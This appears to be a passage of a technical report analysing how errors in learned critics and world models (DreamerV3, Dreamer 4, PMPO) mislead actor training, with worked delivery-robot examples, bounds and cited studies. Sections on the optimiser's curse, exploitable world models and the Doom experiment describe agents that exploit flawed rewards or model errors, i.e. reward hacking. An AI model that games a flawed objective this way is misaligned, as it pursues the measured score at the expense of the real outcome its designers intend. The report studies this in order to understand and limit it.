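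Baseline errors still make the gradient noisier, because they cancel only on average. With the correct baseline of 11, a sample of A and a sample of B both give a gradient of −0.5. With a baseline of 14, a sample of A gives −2 and a sample of B gives +1. The average is still −0.5, but the actor needs more samples to estimate it accurately.

A uniform error also stops being harmless when one action ends the episode. Suppose the robot can leave the parcel at a collection point, which ends the delivery at a cost of 12, or drive on at a true cost of 14. If the critic's cost estimates are 3 too low at every state, driving on appears to cost 11. The collection point still appears to cost 12 because its target contains no prediction from the critic. The robot therefore drives on, even though that costs 2 more.

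### How much of the error gets through

The errors in the table are errors in the λ-return, which combines the critic's predictions with imagined rewards. For the first action of a DreamerV3 rollout, the prediction at the next state has a weight of 5% and the prediction at the last state has a weight of 47%, as calculated earlier. An error at only one state would have to be −60 at the next state or −6.4 at the last state to lower the return by 3. If the critic makes the same error at all 15 predicted states after B, an error of −3.1 at each is enough.

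Critic error affects actions late in the rollout more than early ones. The target for the last imagined action is a single cost plus the critic's discounted prediction, so an error of −3 in that prediction shifts the target by almost −3.

Critic error can also enter the actor's update through the scaling factor S. DreamerV3 sets S to the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the λ-returns, smoothed over training steps, and divides every advantage by S unless S is below 1. It uses percentiles so that a few outliers don't distort the scale. But if the returns normally span 50, and a tenth of them come from a region where the critic underestimates value by 500, S rises to more than 500. Advantages everywhere else then count about a tenth as much against the fixed bonus for randomness. The actor's choices in unaffected regions become more random, though the scaling doesn't reverse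 any preference.

### The pathwise route

The actor in *Dream to Control* learns in another way. The world model, the critic and the actor are all neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the next state and how that would alter the predicted cost. For a single imagined step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta G = \frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial\hat c}{\partial a} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial \hat s'}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial\hat V}{\partial s'}\right)$$

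For longer rollouts, the gradient calculation runs back through every imagined step. The actor's random choices don't block it, because the program draws the random numbers first and then treats each action as a fixed function of those numbers and the actor's weights.

This formula uses the critic's slope $\partial\hat V/\partial s'$, not its predicted value. A critic whose predictions are all 100 too low therefore still gives the correct gradient, provided the episode is certain to continue. If the predicted probability that the episode ends depends on the action, the predicted value also matters, for the same reason as at the collection point.

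A critic can also be almost exactly right and have a useless slope. Let s be the robot's position in metres, and suppose the critic's prediction is

$$\hat V(s) = V(s) + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,s)$$

where V(s) is correct. The value error is never more than 0.01. But the derivative of the added term is 10 cos(1000 s), so the slope error can be as large as 10. If the true cost rises by 2 per metre, the critic's slope lies anywhere between −8 and 12, and it has the wrong sign at 44% of all positions.

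Real networks rarely oscillate every six millimetres, but slower oscillations can cause the same problem. An error that swings between −1 and +1 once per metre is small next to a remaining cost of 40, but its slope reaches 6.3.

The actor's randomness reduces this effect. If the critic and the model are smooth, both routes estimate the same average gradient, because both measure how the average predicted cost changes with the weights. When the actor's random choices spread the robot's next position with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the ripple averages out almost completely, although single samples still vary widely. With a spread of one millimetre, the average slope error can still reach 6.1. The more widely the actor spreads its actions, the less its update depends on the critic's slope at a single point and the more it depends on differences in the critic's output between points.

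Dreamer agents have switched between the two routes. DreamerV2 can mix them, and Hafner and colleagues found that REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari games, while the pathwise route did so on continuous control. They describe REINFORCE as unbiased but noisy, and their version of the pathwise route as less noisy but biased, because it approximates gradients through discrete choices. REINFORCE is unbiased only with respect to sampling, so if critic error makes the λ-return wrong, averaging over more samples still gives the wrong gradient.

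DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE for all tasks. Krinner and colleagues keep most of DreamerV3's design for their racing drones but return to pathwise gradients, which they say are less noisy, especially when the dynamics are smooth.

### Training the critic's slope

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, made the importance of the slope precise for deterministic actors whose critic rates a state and an action together. If δ(s,a) is the critic's error and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the actor's output can react to its weights, the error in the actor's gradient is at most

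$$\frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left\|\nabla_a\,\delta(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}\right\|$$

The bound depends on the slope of δ with respect to the action, not on the size of δ. It guarantees a good gradient when the slope is accurate, but because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that every slope error does harm. It is also loose at long horizons, since 1/(1 − γ) is 333 at DreamerV3's discount factor.

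D'Oro and Jaśkowski based a training method called MAGE on the bound. MAGE reduces both the difference between the critic's prediction and its one-step target and the slope of that difference with respect to the action. It calculates the slope through a learned world model. They tested MAGE on simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, against a version that differed only in the critic's loss and two agents without a world model. Over the first 100,000 steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as all three on every task.

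When trained on the slope alone, however, the critic tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions. D'Oro and Jaśkowski could not identify why, and they had to keep the ordinary value error in the loss. The slope also comes from the learned model, so MAGE replaces some fit error with any error in the model's slopes.

Slopes are harder to learn in random environments. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, argue that MAGE struggles there because it learns a single slope, although the true slope varies from outcome to outcome. Their critic learns the joint distribution of the return and its slope. They prove that repeated bootstrapping of the two converges to a unique solution if γκ is below 1, where κ grows with how sharply the environment and the actor respond to small changes. If a tiny steering error can decide whether the robot hits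 a kerb, κ may be large. The guarantee then holds only with a smaller γ, which makes the agent more short-sighted.

Another option is to avoid differentiating the critic. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) estimates the slope from the critic's values at pairs of randomly shifted actions. In the ripple example, comparing two positions ten centimetres apart would give a slope error of at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 instead of 10. But the estimate misses real features smaller than the distance between the points.

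### Dreamer 4 keeps only the sign

Dreamer 4 trains its actor with PMPO, a method from Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*. It sorts imagined actions into two sets, $D_{\text{cheap}}$ for those that cost no more than the critic predicted and $D_{\text{dear}}$ for those that cost more. The loss in Hafner and colleagues' version is

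$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\alpha}{|D_{\text{cheap}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{cheap}}}\log\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|D_{\text{dear}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{dear}}}\log\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, where the last term penalises the actor for departing from a frozen copy that imitates human players. Training makes the cheap actions more likely and the dear ones less likely, and the size of the advantage plays no part. Hafner and colleagues chose this because Dreamer 4 learns 20 tasks at once, and tasks with large returns would otherwise dominate the others.

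The sign of the advantage alone can carry a lot of information. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on recordings of a robot arm stacking objects, using a learned value function only to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. An agent that imitated all the recordings earned an average reward of 24. Training on both kinds of label as well raised the average to 93, and most of the gain came from the labels for bad actions.

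PMPO limits the damage from large critic errors by using only the sign of the advantage. If a hallucinated state makes one imagined action look 300 better than expected, DreamerV3's loss weights that action 300 times as heavily as one that looks 1 better, while PMPO weights them equally. A large error that recurs still does harm under PMPO, because it pushes the actor in the same direction in every batch.

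Real differences in cost lose their size as well. Take the earlier plaza with its rare collision, which costs 30 in 99 crossings out of 100 and 40 on average, and let the road cost 32 or 38 with equal probability, depending on traffic. If the actor takes each half the time, a correct critic predicts 37.5. The plaza beats that number in 99% of rollouts and the road in only 50%, so PMPO pushes the actor towards the plaza even though nothing in the critic or the model is wrong. Under REINFORCE, the one collision would outweigh the 99 cheap crossings. (If the collision lies beyond the end of the rollout, every plaza rollout comes out at the critic's average of 40, and PMPO prefers the road.)

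PMPO amplifies critic errors when advantages are near zero. Suppose two streets both have a true remaining cost of 40, and the critic's prediction for one of them is 0.02 too low. This error barely changes REINFORCE's update. But PMPO can label that street better and the other worse in every rollout, and push the actor towards it as strongly as if it lowered the remaining cost by 50. The direct harm is small because the streets are equally good, but these updates to the actor's weights compete with updates that matter.

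The proof that baseline error cancels relies on subtracting the baseline from the return, so it doesn't carry over to PMPO, which uses the baseline as a threshold. In the earlier example, actions A and B have costs of 10 and 12. With the correct baseline of 11, A falls below the threshold and B above it. If the baseline is 3 too low, both fall above it, and the actor learns nothing on average about which is better. With a single sample, the update just makes the sampled action less likely, and Dreamer 4 starts only one rollout from each recorded context.

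When costs vary between rollouts, a baseline error can reverse the actor's preference. Suppose A always costs 10, while B costs 8 or 16 with equal probability and so averages 12. With a baseline of 11, A's cost is always below the baseline and B's is below it half the time, so the actor moves towards A. With a baseline of 9, A's cost is always above the baseline and B's is still below it half the time, so the actor moves towards B. Under REINFORCE, the same error of 2 would not change the average update.

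A critic error does less damage when it is shared across a whole region of states, because it shifts the return along with the baseline. With DreamerV3's horizon and λ, a critic that is 10 too low everywhere makes the first return of a rollout 9.7 too low, so the difference between return and baseline is off by only 0.3. A baseline error at the current state is dangerous when later states do not share it.

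Baseline errors in one part of town also affect updates elsewhere, because the cheap and expensive actions are averaged separately. If those errors put 900 of 1,000 imagined actions in the expensive set, each of the 100 cheap actions counts nine times as much as each expensive one, even in parts of town where the critic is right.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoided the threshold in their simulated control experiments. Their actor proposed four actions in each state, and they labelled the two with the highest predicted values good and the other two bad. Adding the same constant to all four predictions doesn't change these labels. Dreamer 4 samples only one action per imagined state, so it has to label that action by comparing it with the critic's baseline.

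### Ranking accuracy as a measure of harm

As the errors for actions A and B showed, the average size of the critic's value error is a poor measure of the harm it does. A better measure is *ranking accuracy*, which is whether the critic correctly orders two actions available in the same state. This measure also applies to the pathwise route, because the sign of the slope gives the ranking of two neighbouring actions. The critic with the ripple correctly ranks positions a metre apart but often misranks positions a millimetre apart.

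Ranking accuracy still needs to be weighted by the difference in cost. Without weighting, misordering costs of 10 and 10.1 counts as much as misordering costs of 30 and 1,030.

A critic's value predictions can become more accurate while it still ranks actions poorly. *VinePPO* (2024) examined the value network of PPO, an actor-critic method, while it trained language models on reasoning problems. The accuracy of the network's value predictions rose gradually to 65%. But for most of the training, the network did little better than chance at giving the highest value to the best of five next steps sampled from the same point.

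Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured both the ranking and how useful it is. Their agent, the language model Qwen3-4B, plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. It earns a reward of 1 if it finishes a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the critic estimates the probability of success. Gao and colleagues trained this critic with PPO on the results of real episodes, not imagined rollouts.

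At every step the agent proposed four actions. Gao and colleagues tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, had the critic rate the resulting states, and carried out the action that led to the highest-rated one. This one-step planning left the actor's weights unchanged. Over 274 games, success rose to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the most common of its four proposals. A control that checked only whether an action finished the task reached 59.5%, so most of the gain came from rating intermediate states.

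The same critic looked weak in a direct test of how it ranked actions. At randomly chosen states, Gao and colleagues played each proposed action and then continued the game three times to estimate its chance of success. The critic correctly ordered 57% of the 195 pairs of actions whose estimates differed. The critic's values for the two actions were within 0.008 of each other in half of all pairs. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of pairs with the smaller gaps in value and 71% in the quarter with the largest. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

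These numbers are consistent if the critic orders actions with similar values almost at random, which does little harm, but gets most of the pairs that matter right. The 57% probably also understates the critic's accuracy. If two actions had true success rates of 50% and 60% and each was continued three times, even a perfect critic would appear to be right in only 63% of the cases where the results differed. With 195 pairs, the margin of error is large too, about seven percentage points either way.

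Replacing the real next states with predictions from a learned world model lowered success only to 66.4%. The model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether an actor can learn from such rankings. They recorded 8,042 decisions in 500 new games, labelled each with the action that the world model and critic ranked highest, and trained the actor on these labels without any game reward. The labels recorded only which action ranked first, not by how much. Playing alone afterwards, the actor succeeded in 65.3% of games, up from 57.1%. Training it on its own most common proposals instead gave 56.9%, so the improvement came from the rankings.

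A Dreamer critic may rank actions better or worse than this one, since it learns from imagined costs and its actor often chooses among continuous movements instead of a few sentences. The same test would work on a Dreamer critic, but the result would depend on what the critic's ranking is compared with. Comparing it with long rollouts in the world model reveals only misrankings due to fit error. In the worked example of the four errors, the critic ranks the plaza ahead of the road, which would match those rollouts but not real deliveries, which cost 50 on average through the plaza and 45 by the road.

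## Why optimisation selects for errors in the critic and the model

Training moves the actor towards the behaviour with the lowest predicted cost. A prediction can be low because the true cost is low, or because the critic or the world model underestimates it, and the actor is updated the same way in both cases. The trained behaviour therefore tends to have a more optimistic prediction error than behaviour picked at random, even if the errors average zero over everything the actor could do.

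### The optimiser's curse

The same effect appears when people choose between projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average.

Suppose the delivery robot compares plans that all have a true return of −10. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The more plans the robot compares, the higher the best estimated return will be on average.

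| Plans compared | Lowest predicted cost, on average | Average error of that prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | −3.2 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result. In terms of cost, let a be the plan with the lowest prediction and b the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

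$$\hat V_a - V_a \;\le\; \hat V_a - V_b \;\le\; \hat V_b - V_b$$

because no plan truly costs less than b and no plan has a lower prediction than a. The critic's errors play no part in determining b, so its error averages zero. The error of the chosen plan a therefore averages zero or less. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

The curse is weaker when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the better of the two predictions is too favourable 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too favourable only half the time and the bias disappears. A critic tends to make similar errors in similar states, so a thousand slightly different routes across the plaza give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of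 a large error.

The curse is also weaker when the plans' true costs differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their original figures, calculated the effect for three plans with equally spaced true costs. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the cost estimate for the chosen plan is too low by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and that plan is the best one 73% of the time. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the bias falls to 0.07 and the chosen plan is the best one 98% of the time.

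An overoptimistic estimate does not always lead to a bad decision. If all plans have a true cost of 10, every choice is equally good. The danger is greater when some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar road has a cost of 9, which the robot predicts exactly, and 100 unfamiliar routes each have a true cost of 10, predicted with the same errors as before. The lowest predicted cost among the unfamiliar routes will be about 7.5, so the robot will almost certainly choose that route, and its actual cost will be 1 higher than the familiar road's.

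### From picking a plan to training an actor

A planner such as TD-MPC2 is close to this textbook case, because it scores many action sequences and keeps the best. An actor instead changes gradually. Let J(θ) be the true cumulative cost of an actor with weights θ, and let E(θ) be the error in the predicted cost, so that training lowers J(θ) + E(θ). A small step of size α down the gradient changes the error by about

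$$-\alpha\left(\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2 + \nabla E\cdot\nabla J\right)$$

The squared term always makes the error more optimistic. The other term depends on whether the changes that lower the error also lower the true cost. If the two are unrelated, this term averages zero, and each step makes the prediction a little more optimistic. Near the best possible behaviour, ∇J is close to zero, so almost all further reduction in the predicted cost comes from the error.

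For example, let x be the robot's speed across the plaza minus the ideal speed, in kilometres per hour. Suppose the true cost is 50 + 2x², but the model underestimates the risk of driving fast, so its estimate has an error of −4x.

| Speed above ideal, x | True cost | Predicted cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 68 | 80 | +12 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| +1 | 52 | 48 | −4 |

If training starts at x = −3, both costs fall until the robot reaches the ideal speed. After that, the predicted cost drops by another 2 while the true cost rises by 2. Training stops at x = 1, where the true cost is rising fast enough that another small increase in speed would add as much true cost as the error would subtract from the prediction.

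Experimenters have seen this pattern with flawed reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which the measured and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the measured reward kept rising.

Following a gradient is a very efficient way to search, even though it changes the actor gradually instead of comparing a thousand plans. For an actor with 10,000 weights, the best of 1,000 small random changes lowers the predicted cost by only about 3% as much as a gradient step of the same length. Gradient steps exploit errors in the predicted cost as efficiently as they find real reductions.

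However, the actor can't jump to a distant error the way a planner can pick any plan on its list. If the critic badly overestimates the value of a street that no rollout reaches, the actor gets no signal to go there. To reach such an error, it usually needs a path along which the predicted value keeps rising. The critic and often the model also keep training, so an error may disappear before the actor has moved far towards it.

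### Errors that imagination corrects and errors it confirms

Once the actor favours a place whose cost is underestimated, more imagined rollouts pass through it, and the critic trains on the costs in those rollouts. Whether this corrects the underestimate depends on the kind of error.

Take the plaza from the worked example of the four errors. A crossing costs 33 in the model and 50 in reality, both under the written cost function, and the road costs 45. Suppose the critic now predicts only 25. As the actor shifts to the plaza, rollouts there come out at 33 on average, and the critic's prediction rises towards 33. Imagination has removed a fit error of −8. (It can't do this at edge-of-reach states, because no rollout continues from them.)

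The remaining error of −17 comes from the world model, which predicts too few collisions and too small a penalty for each. Every imagined crossing has the same errors, so more training in imagination only makes the critic estimate the wrong value more precisely. The critic still rates the plaza above the road, so the actor keeps choosing the plaza.

Real crossings can correct this error. If the robot keeps collecting data as DreamerV3 does, its buffer will gradually fill with recordings of the plaza, including collisions. Once the model has learned the right penalty for a collision, the plaza will have a lower predicted return than the road if the predicted risk exceeds 1.5%. The true risk is 2%, so with enough data the actor will choose the road again.

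The actor may then move on to another underestimated route. Suppose ten routes all take 10 minutes, and each prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low. A robot that learns a route's true time by driving it will first try the route with the lowest prediction, find that it takes 10 minutes, and switch to the next one with a prediction below 10. On average, it will drive five routes before no untried route has a prediction below 10 minutes.

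A robot that learns from a fixed dataset, as Dreamer 4 does, settles on the first of these routes and never gets the data that would show it costs 10. Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 can have a similar problem even while it collects data, because its planner avoids the overvalued actions that its actor has learned to prefer.

Collecting the missing data is often impractical. Recordings of near-accidents, for example, are expensive or dangerous to get (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026). *RENEW* illustrates the problem with a maze in which an imagined route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a possible route takes seven.

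After training on 500 recorded transitions, their maze models predicted 84% to 88% of transitions correctly, depending on the size of the maze. Most of the wrong predictions probably offer no shortcut, but an actor trained to minimise the number of steps is rewarded for finding the ones that do.

### Doom inside a learned model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains an early measurement of the effect. In its Doom task, monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the agent must dodge them by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

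Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a world model to predict the next frame's code and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller learned movements that kept the monsters from shooting in some rollouts. It also learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they began to form, but neither tactic works in the real game.

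A setting called *temperature* determines how randomly the model draws the next code from its predicted distribution. At low temperatures, the model nearly always produces the most likely outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
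| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful, since they did no better in the real game than random actions, which score 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in training.

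Ha and Schmidhuber trained this agent by evolution, which is close to the literal selection in the optimiser's curse. The agent had no critic, so there was no fit error to exploit. The cost predictor couldn't be wrong either, since the score counts only steps. The difference between the scores of 2,086 and 193 therefore comes almost entirely from dynamics error, including missed deaths.

However, selection does not explain all of that difference. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller would get a perfect score there, so training in the model could not teach the agent to dodge rather than stand still. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of selection, because they vanished only in response to particular movements that training had found.

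The controller's inputs probably made such tricks easier to find. It received the model's internal memory along with the code for the current frame, and Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this let it explore ways to manipulate that memory directly. A Dreamer actor also receives its model's memory as part of the model state. But Dreamer's rollouts last only about 15 steps and restart from recorded situations, so the actor has less time to steer the model into unusual states.

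Doom is still a standard example, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". One could repeat the test on a modern Dreamer agent by running the trained actor for long episodes in both its world model and the real environment and comparing the average returns. Hafner and colleagues' success rates for Dreamer 4 provide only half of this comparison, because they come from the real game, not from imagination.

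### How far a model can misjudge one policy

In 2002, Kearns and Singh introduced the *simulation lemma*, a standard bound in reinforcement learning theory. It limits the gap between a policy's value in the real environment and its value in a model, given limits on how wrong the model can be.

Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let the predicted cost of a step be wrong by at most $\epsilon_c$. The model error δ is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, measured at the state and action where that share is largest. If the robot truly turns left 60% of the time after some action and the model predicts 59%, the error there is 0.01. The original lemma is then

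$$\left|V^\pi_{\hat M,\hat c} - V^\pi_{M,c}\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a cost error of 0.01 can shift the value by up to 3.3. For a model error of 0.01, the formula gives a bound of 1,108, which is useless because the total discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 333.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found out why. The original proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced everything, and it keeps adding. In fact, each step can misplace only 1% of the probability that is still in the right place. After 100 steps, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, is still correct. Their corrected bound is

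$$\left|V^\pi_{\hat M,\hat c} - V^\pi_{M,c}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

which gives 256 for a model error of 0.01 and correct costs.

No smaller bound is possible in general, because Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches it. In their example, a state has a cost of 1 per step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state with zero cost. This error is equivalent to the falsely predicted endings described earlier, which reduced a total of 333 to 77.

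The bound holds for every policy at once, including the one that training selects, so it isn't subject to the optimiser's curse. Lobel and Parr use this to limit the harm from optimising in the wrong model. In the model, the cost of the best policy found there is no higher than the cost of the truly best policy. The model can misjudge each policy's cost by at most the bound, so their real costs differ by at most twice the bound. In the example, twice 256 is 512, which again exceeds the largest possible cost. At long horizons, the guarantee may therefore provide no useful limit.

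### When better in the model means worse in reality

The simulation lemma limits the size of the error, but as the comparison of actions A and B showed, large errors are harmless if they leave the ranking unchanged. Skalse and colleagues studied rankings directly, for reward functions instead of world models. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

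Suppose a robot has three rooms to clean, and the true penalty is 1 for each room left dirty. If the written formula counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though this leaves two rooms dirty instead of one. If the formula counts both the attic and the bedroom, and the robot can't partly clean a room, the formula may give two plans the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

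This safety disappears once the robot can act at random, as Dreamer's actors do. Suppose policy A always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time. Its true average cost is 0.5, and the formula gives the same value. Policy B always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. Its true cost is 1, but the formula gives 0 and so ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If every stochastic policy is available, any two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank every pair identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's total reward, like its cost, is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Outside those two exceptions, some small change in these frequencies lowers one function's sum and raises the other's. The same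 argument applies to cost-prediction error, since a predicted cost function is another cost function.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result from wrong costs to wrong dynamics. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected cumulative cost of policy π in the real environment, and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ its cost in the model, with the same cost function in both. The model is *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ with

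$$J_M(\pi) < J_M(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat M}(\pi') < J_{\hat M}(\pi)$$

The plaza and the road are such a pair. With the collision penalty as written, the plaza's total penalty is 35 in the model and the road's is 45, but the plaza's real total is 50.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy along with all sufficiently similar ones. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable, with the same two exceptions as for cost functions. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

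The proof compares two gradients, which show how the real cost and the model's cost change as the policy changes. If they point in different directions at some policy, a small change can lower one cost while raising the other, and the policies just before and after it form an exploitable pair. If the gradients point the same way everywhere in a region, the two costs rank all policies in that region identically. Most of the proof is spent extending this agreement from a small region to the whole set, because cumulative cost isn't a simple weighted sum of the transition probabilities.

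The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, except in a degenerate case, there is always a cost function that differs usefully from the true one without reversing any ranking on the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no equivalent guarantee. However, its counterexample is a task in which every possible model ranks the three available policies correctly, so it rules out an equivalent theorem without showing that model errors are dangerous.

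### The safe horizon

Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance ε and calls a model ε-exploitable only if the two policies in a reversal differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. The plaza and the road differ by 5 in reality and 10 in the model, so this pair makes the model ε-exploitable for any ε below 5.

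For costs between 0 and 1 and a model error of δ, no pair exceeds the tolerance as long as the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

$$h_{\text{safe}}(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. Suppose one policy is truly better by more than ε, but the other is better by more than ε under the model. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. The safe horizon is the longest horizon at which the bound rules out an error that large.

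At a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 (γ ≈ 0.91). DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 would require an error of at most about 0.000009, or roughly one misplaced transition in 110,000.

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest model error at a tolerance of 1 | Largest model error at a tolerance of 10% of the maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
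| 0.909 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.000009 | 0.00033 |

The last column shows that part of the strictness comes from the fixed tolerance. At a horizon of 333, a tolerance of 1 is only 0.3% of the largest possible cost. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the horizon, the permitted error is roughly inversely proportional to the horizon instead of to its square.

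The effective horizon depends on the discount factor γ, not on the imagination horizon H. If DreamerV3 imagined 5 steps instead of 15, its effective horizon would still be 333 steps, because the critic estimates the discounted reward after the last imagined step. Lowering γ would shorten the effective horizon, but the agent would then ignore distant penalties even when the model predicts them correctly.

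### From possible reversals to actual training

The theorem does not formally cover Dreamer. Its proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, but Dreamer's memory consists of continuous numbers and many of its tasks have continuous actions. The proof also assumes that the policy in each state can change independently of the others. A neural network uses the same weights in all states, so it may be unable to produce every policy in even a small region. The local part of the argument still works for a network. Wherever the gradients of the real and predicted returns with respect to the weights point in different directions, some small change in the weights improves one return and worsens the other.

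The safe horizon is harder to use in practice because δ measures the error at the worst state and action, however rarely the agent encounters them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues raised the accuracy of their models of mazes ten cells wide from 87.6% to 97.2%. If one of the remaining wrong predictions is fully confident, δ is still 1, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps, the same as before the improvement.

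Checking a small δ would also require a lot of data. An event with a probability of 0.000009 occurs once in 110,000 tries on average. DreamerV3's full buffer of five million steps has room for that many tries of only 45 combinations of state and action.

The largest reversal in a given model can be far below the guaranteed worst-case limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two exploitable models of a task with three states and a γ of 0.9. The largest reversal was 4.35 in one model, where the limit was 8.52, and 0.66 in the other, where the limit was 8.79. Both models came from a search through random transition probabilities, so these gaps may not be typical of models learned from data.

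The theorem proves that reversals exist, but not that training will reach them. An actor passes through a limited sequence of policies, and a reversal outside that sequence does no harm. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the path that training takes, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on deliberately flawed reward functions in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

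*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what designers care about. A flawed reward function counts as hackable only if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy and its best policy earns less true reward than that reference policy.

A similar test for world models would be whether an actor trained in the model does worse in reality than the policy it started from. In Doom, the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than random play, while the other three did much better. Dreamer 4 also improved on the imitation-only policy it started from. However, its training penalised departures from that policy, so the result doesn't show how well a less restricted actor trained in the same model would have done.

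## Critics that predict safety costs

The delivery robot's formula assigns a cost of 1 to each second on the road and 1,000 to a collision, so the designers have to decide in advance how much delay a collision is worth. If the collision penalty is too low, the robot learns to hit cyclists to save time, and if it is too high, the robot may never leave the depot. Designers often find it easier to set a limit, such as one collision in 1,000 deliveries, and look for the fastest deliveries within it. Safe reinforcement learning does this by keeping the cost of collisions separate from the cost of time.

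### The constrained problem

At each step the agent receives a task cost $c_t$, which no longer includes the safety penalty, and a *safety cost* $k_t$. In most benchmarks $k_t$ is 1 if the robot touches an obstacle or enters a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. The designers also set a budget b. The problem is then

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t k_t\Big] \le b$$

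Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The agent needs a second critic, which predicts the cumulative safety cost from each state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two networks the reward critic and the cost critic. Because "cost" already means negative reward here, the cost critic is called the *safety critic* in this report.

A Dreamer agent needs few changes to predict safety costs. Its world model learns to predict the safety cost as well as the task cost, and the safety critic trains on λ-returns of the imagined safety costs. Fit error, dynamics error and cost-prediction error can therefore all affect the critic's predictions.

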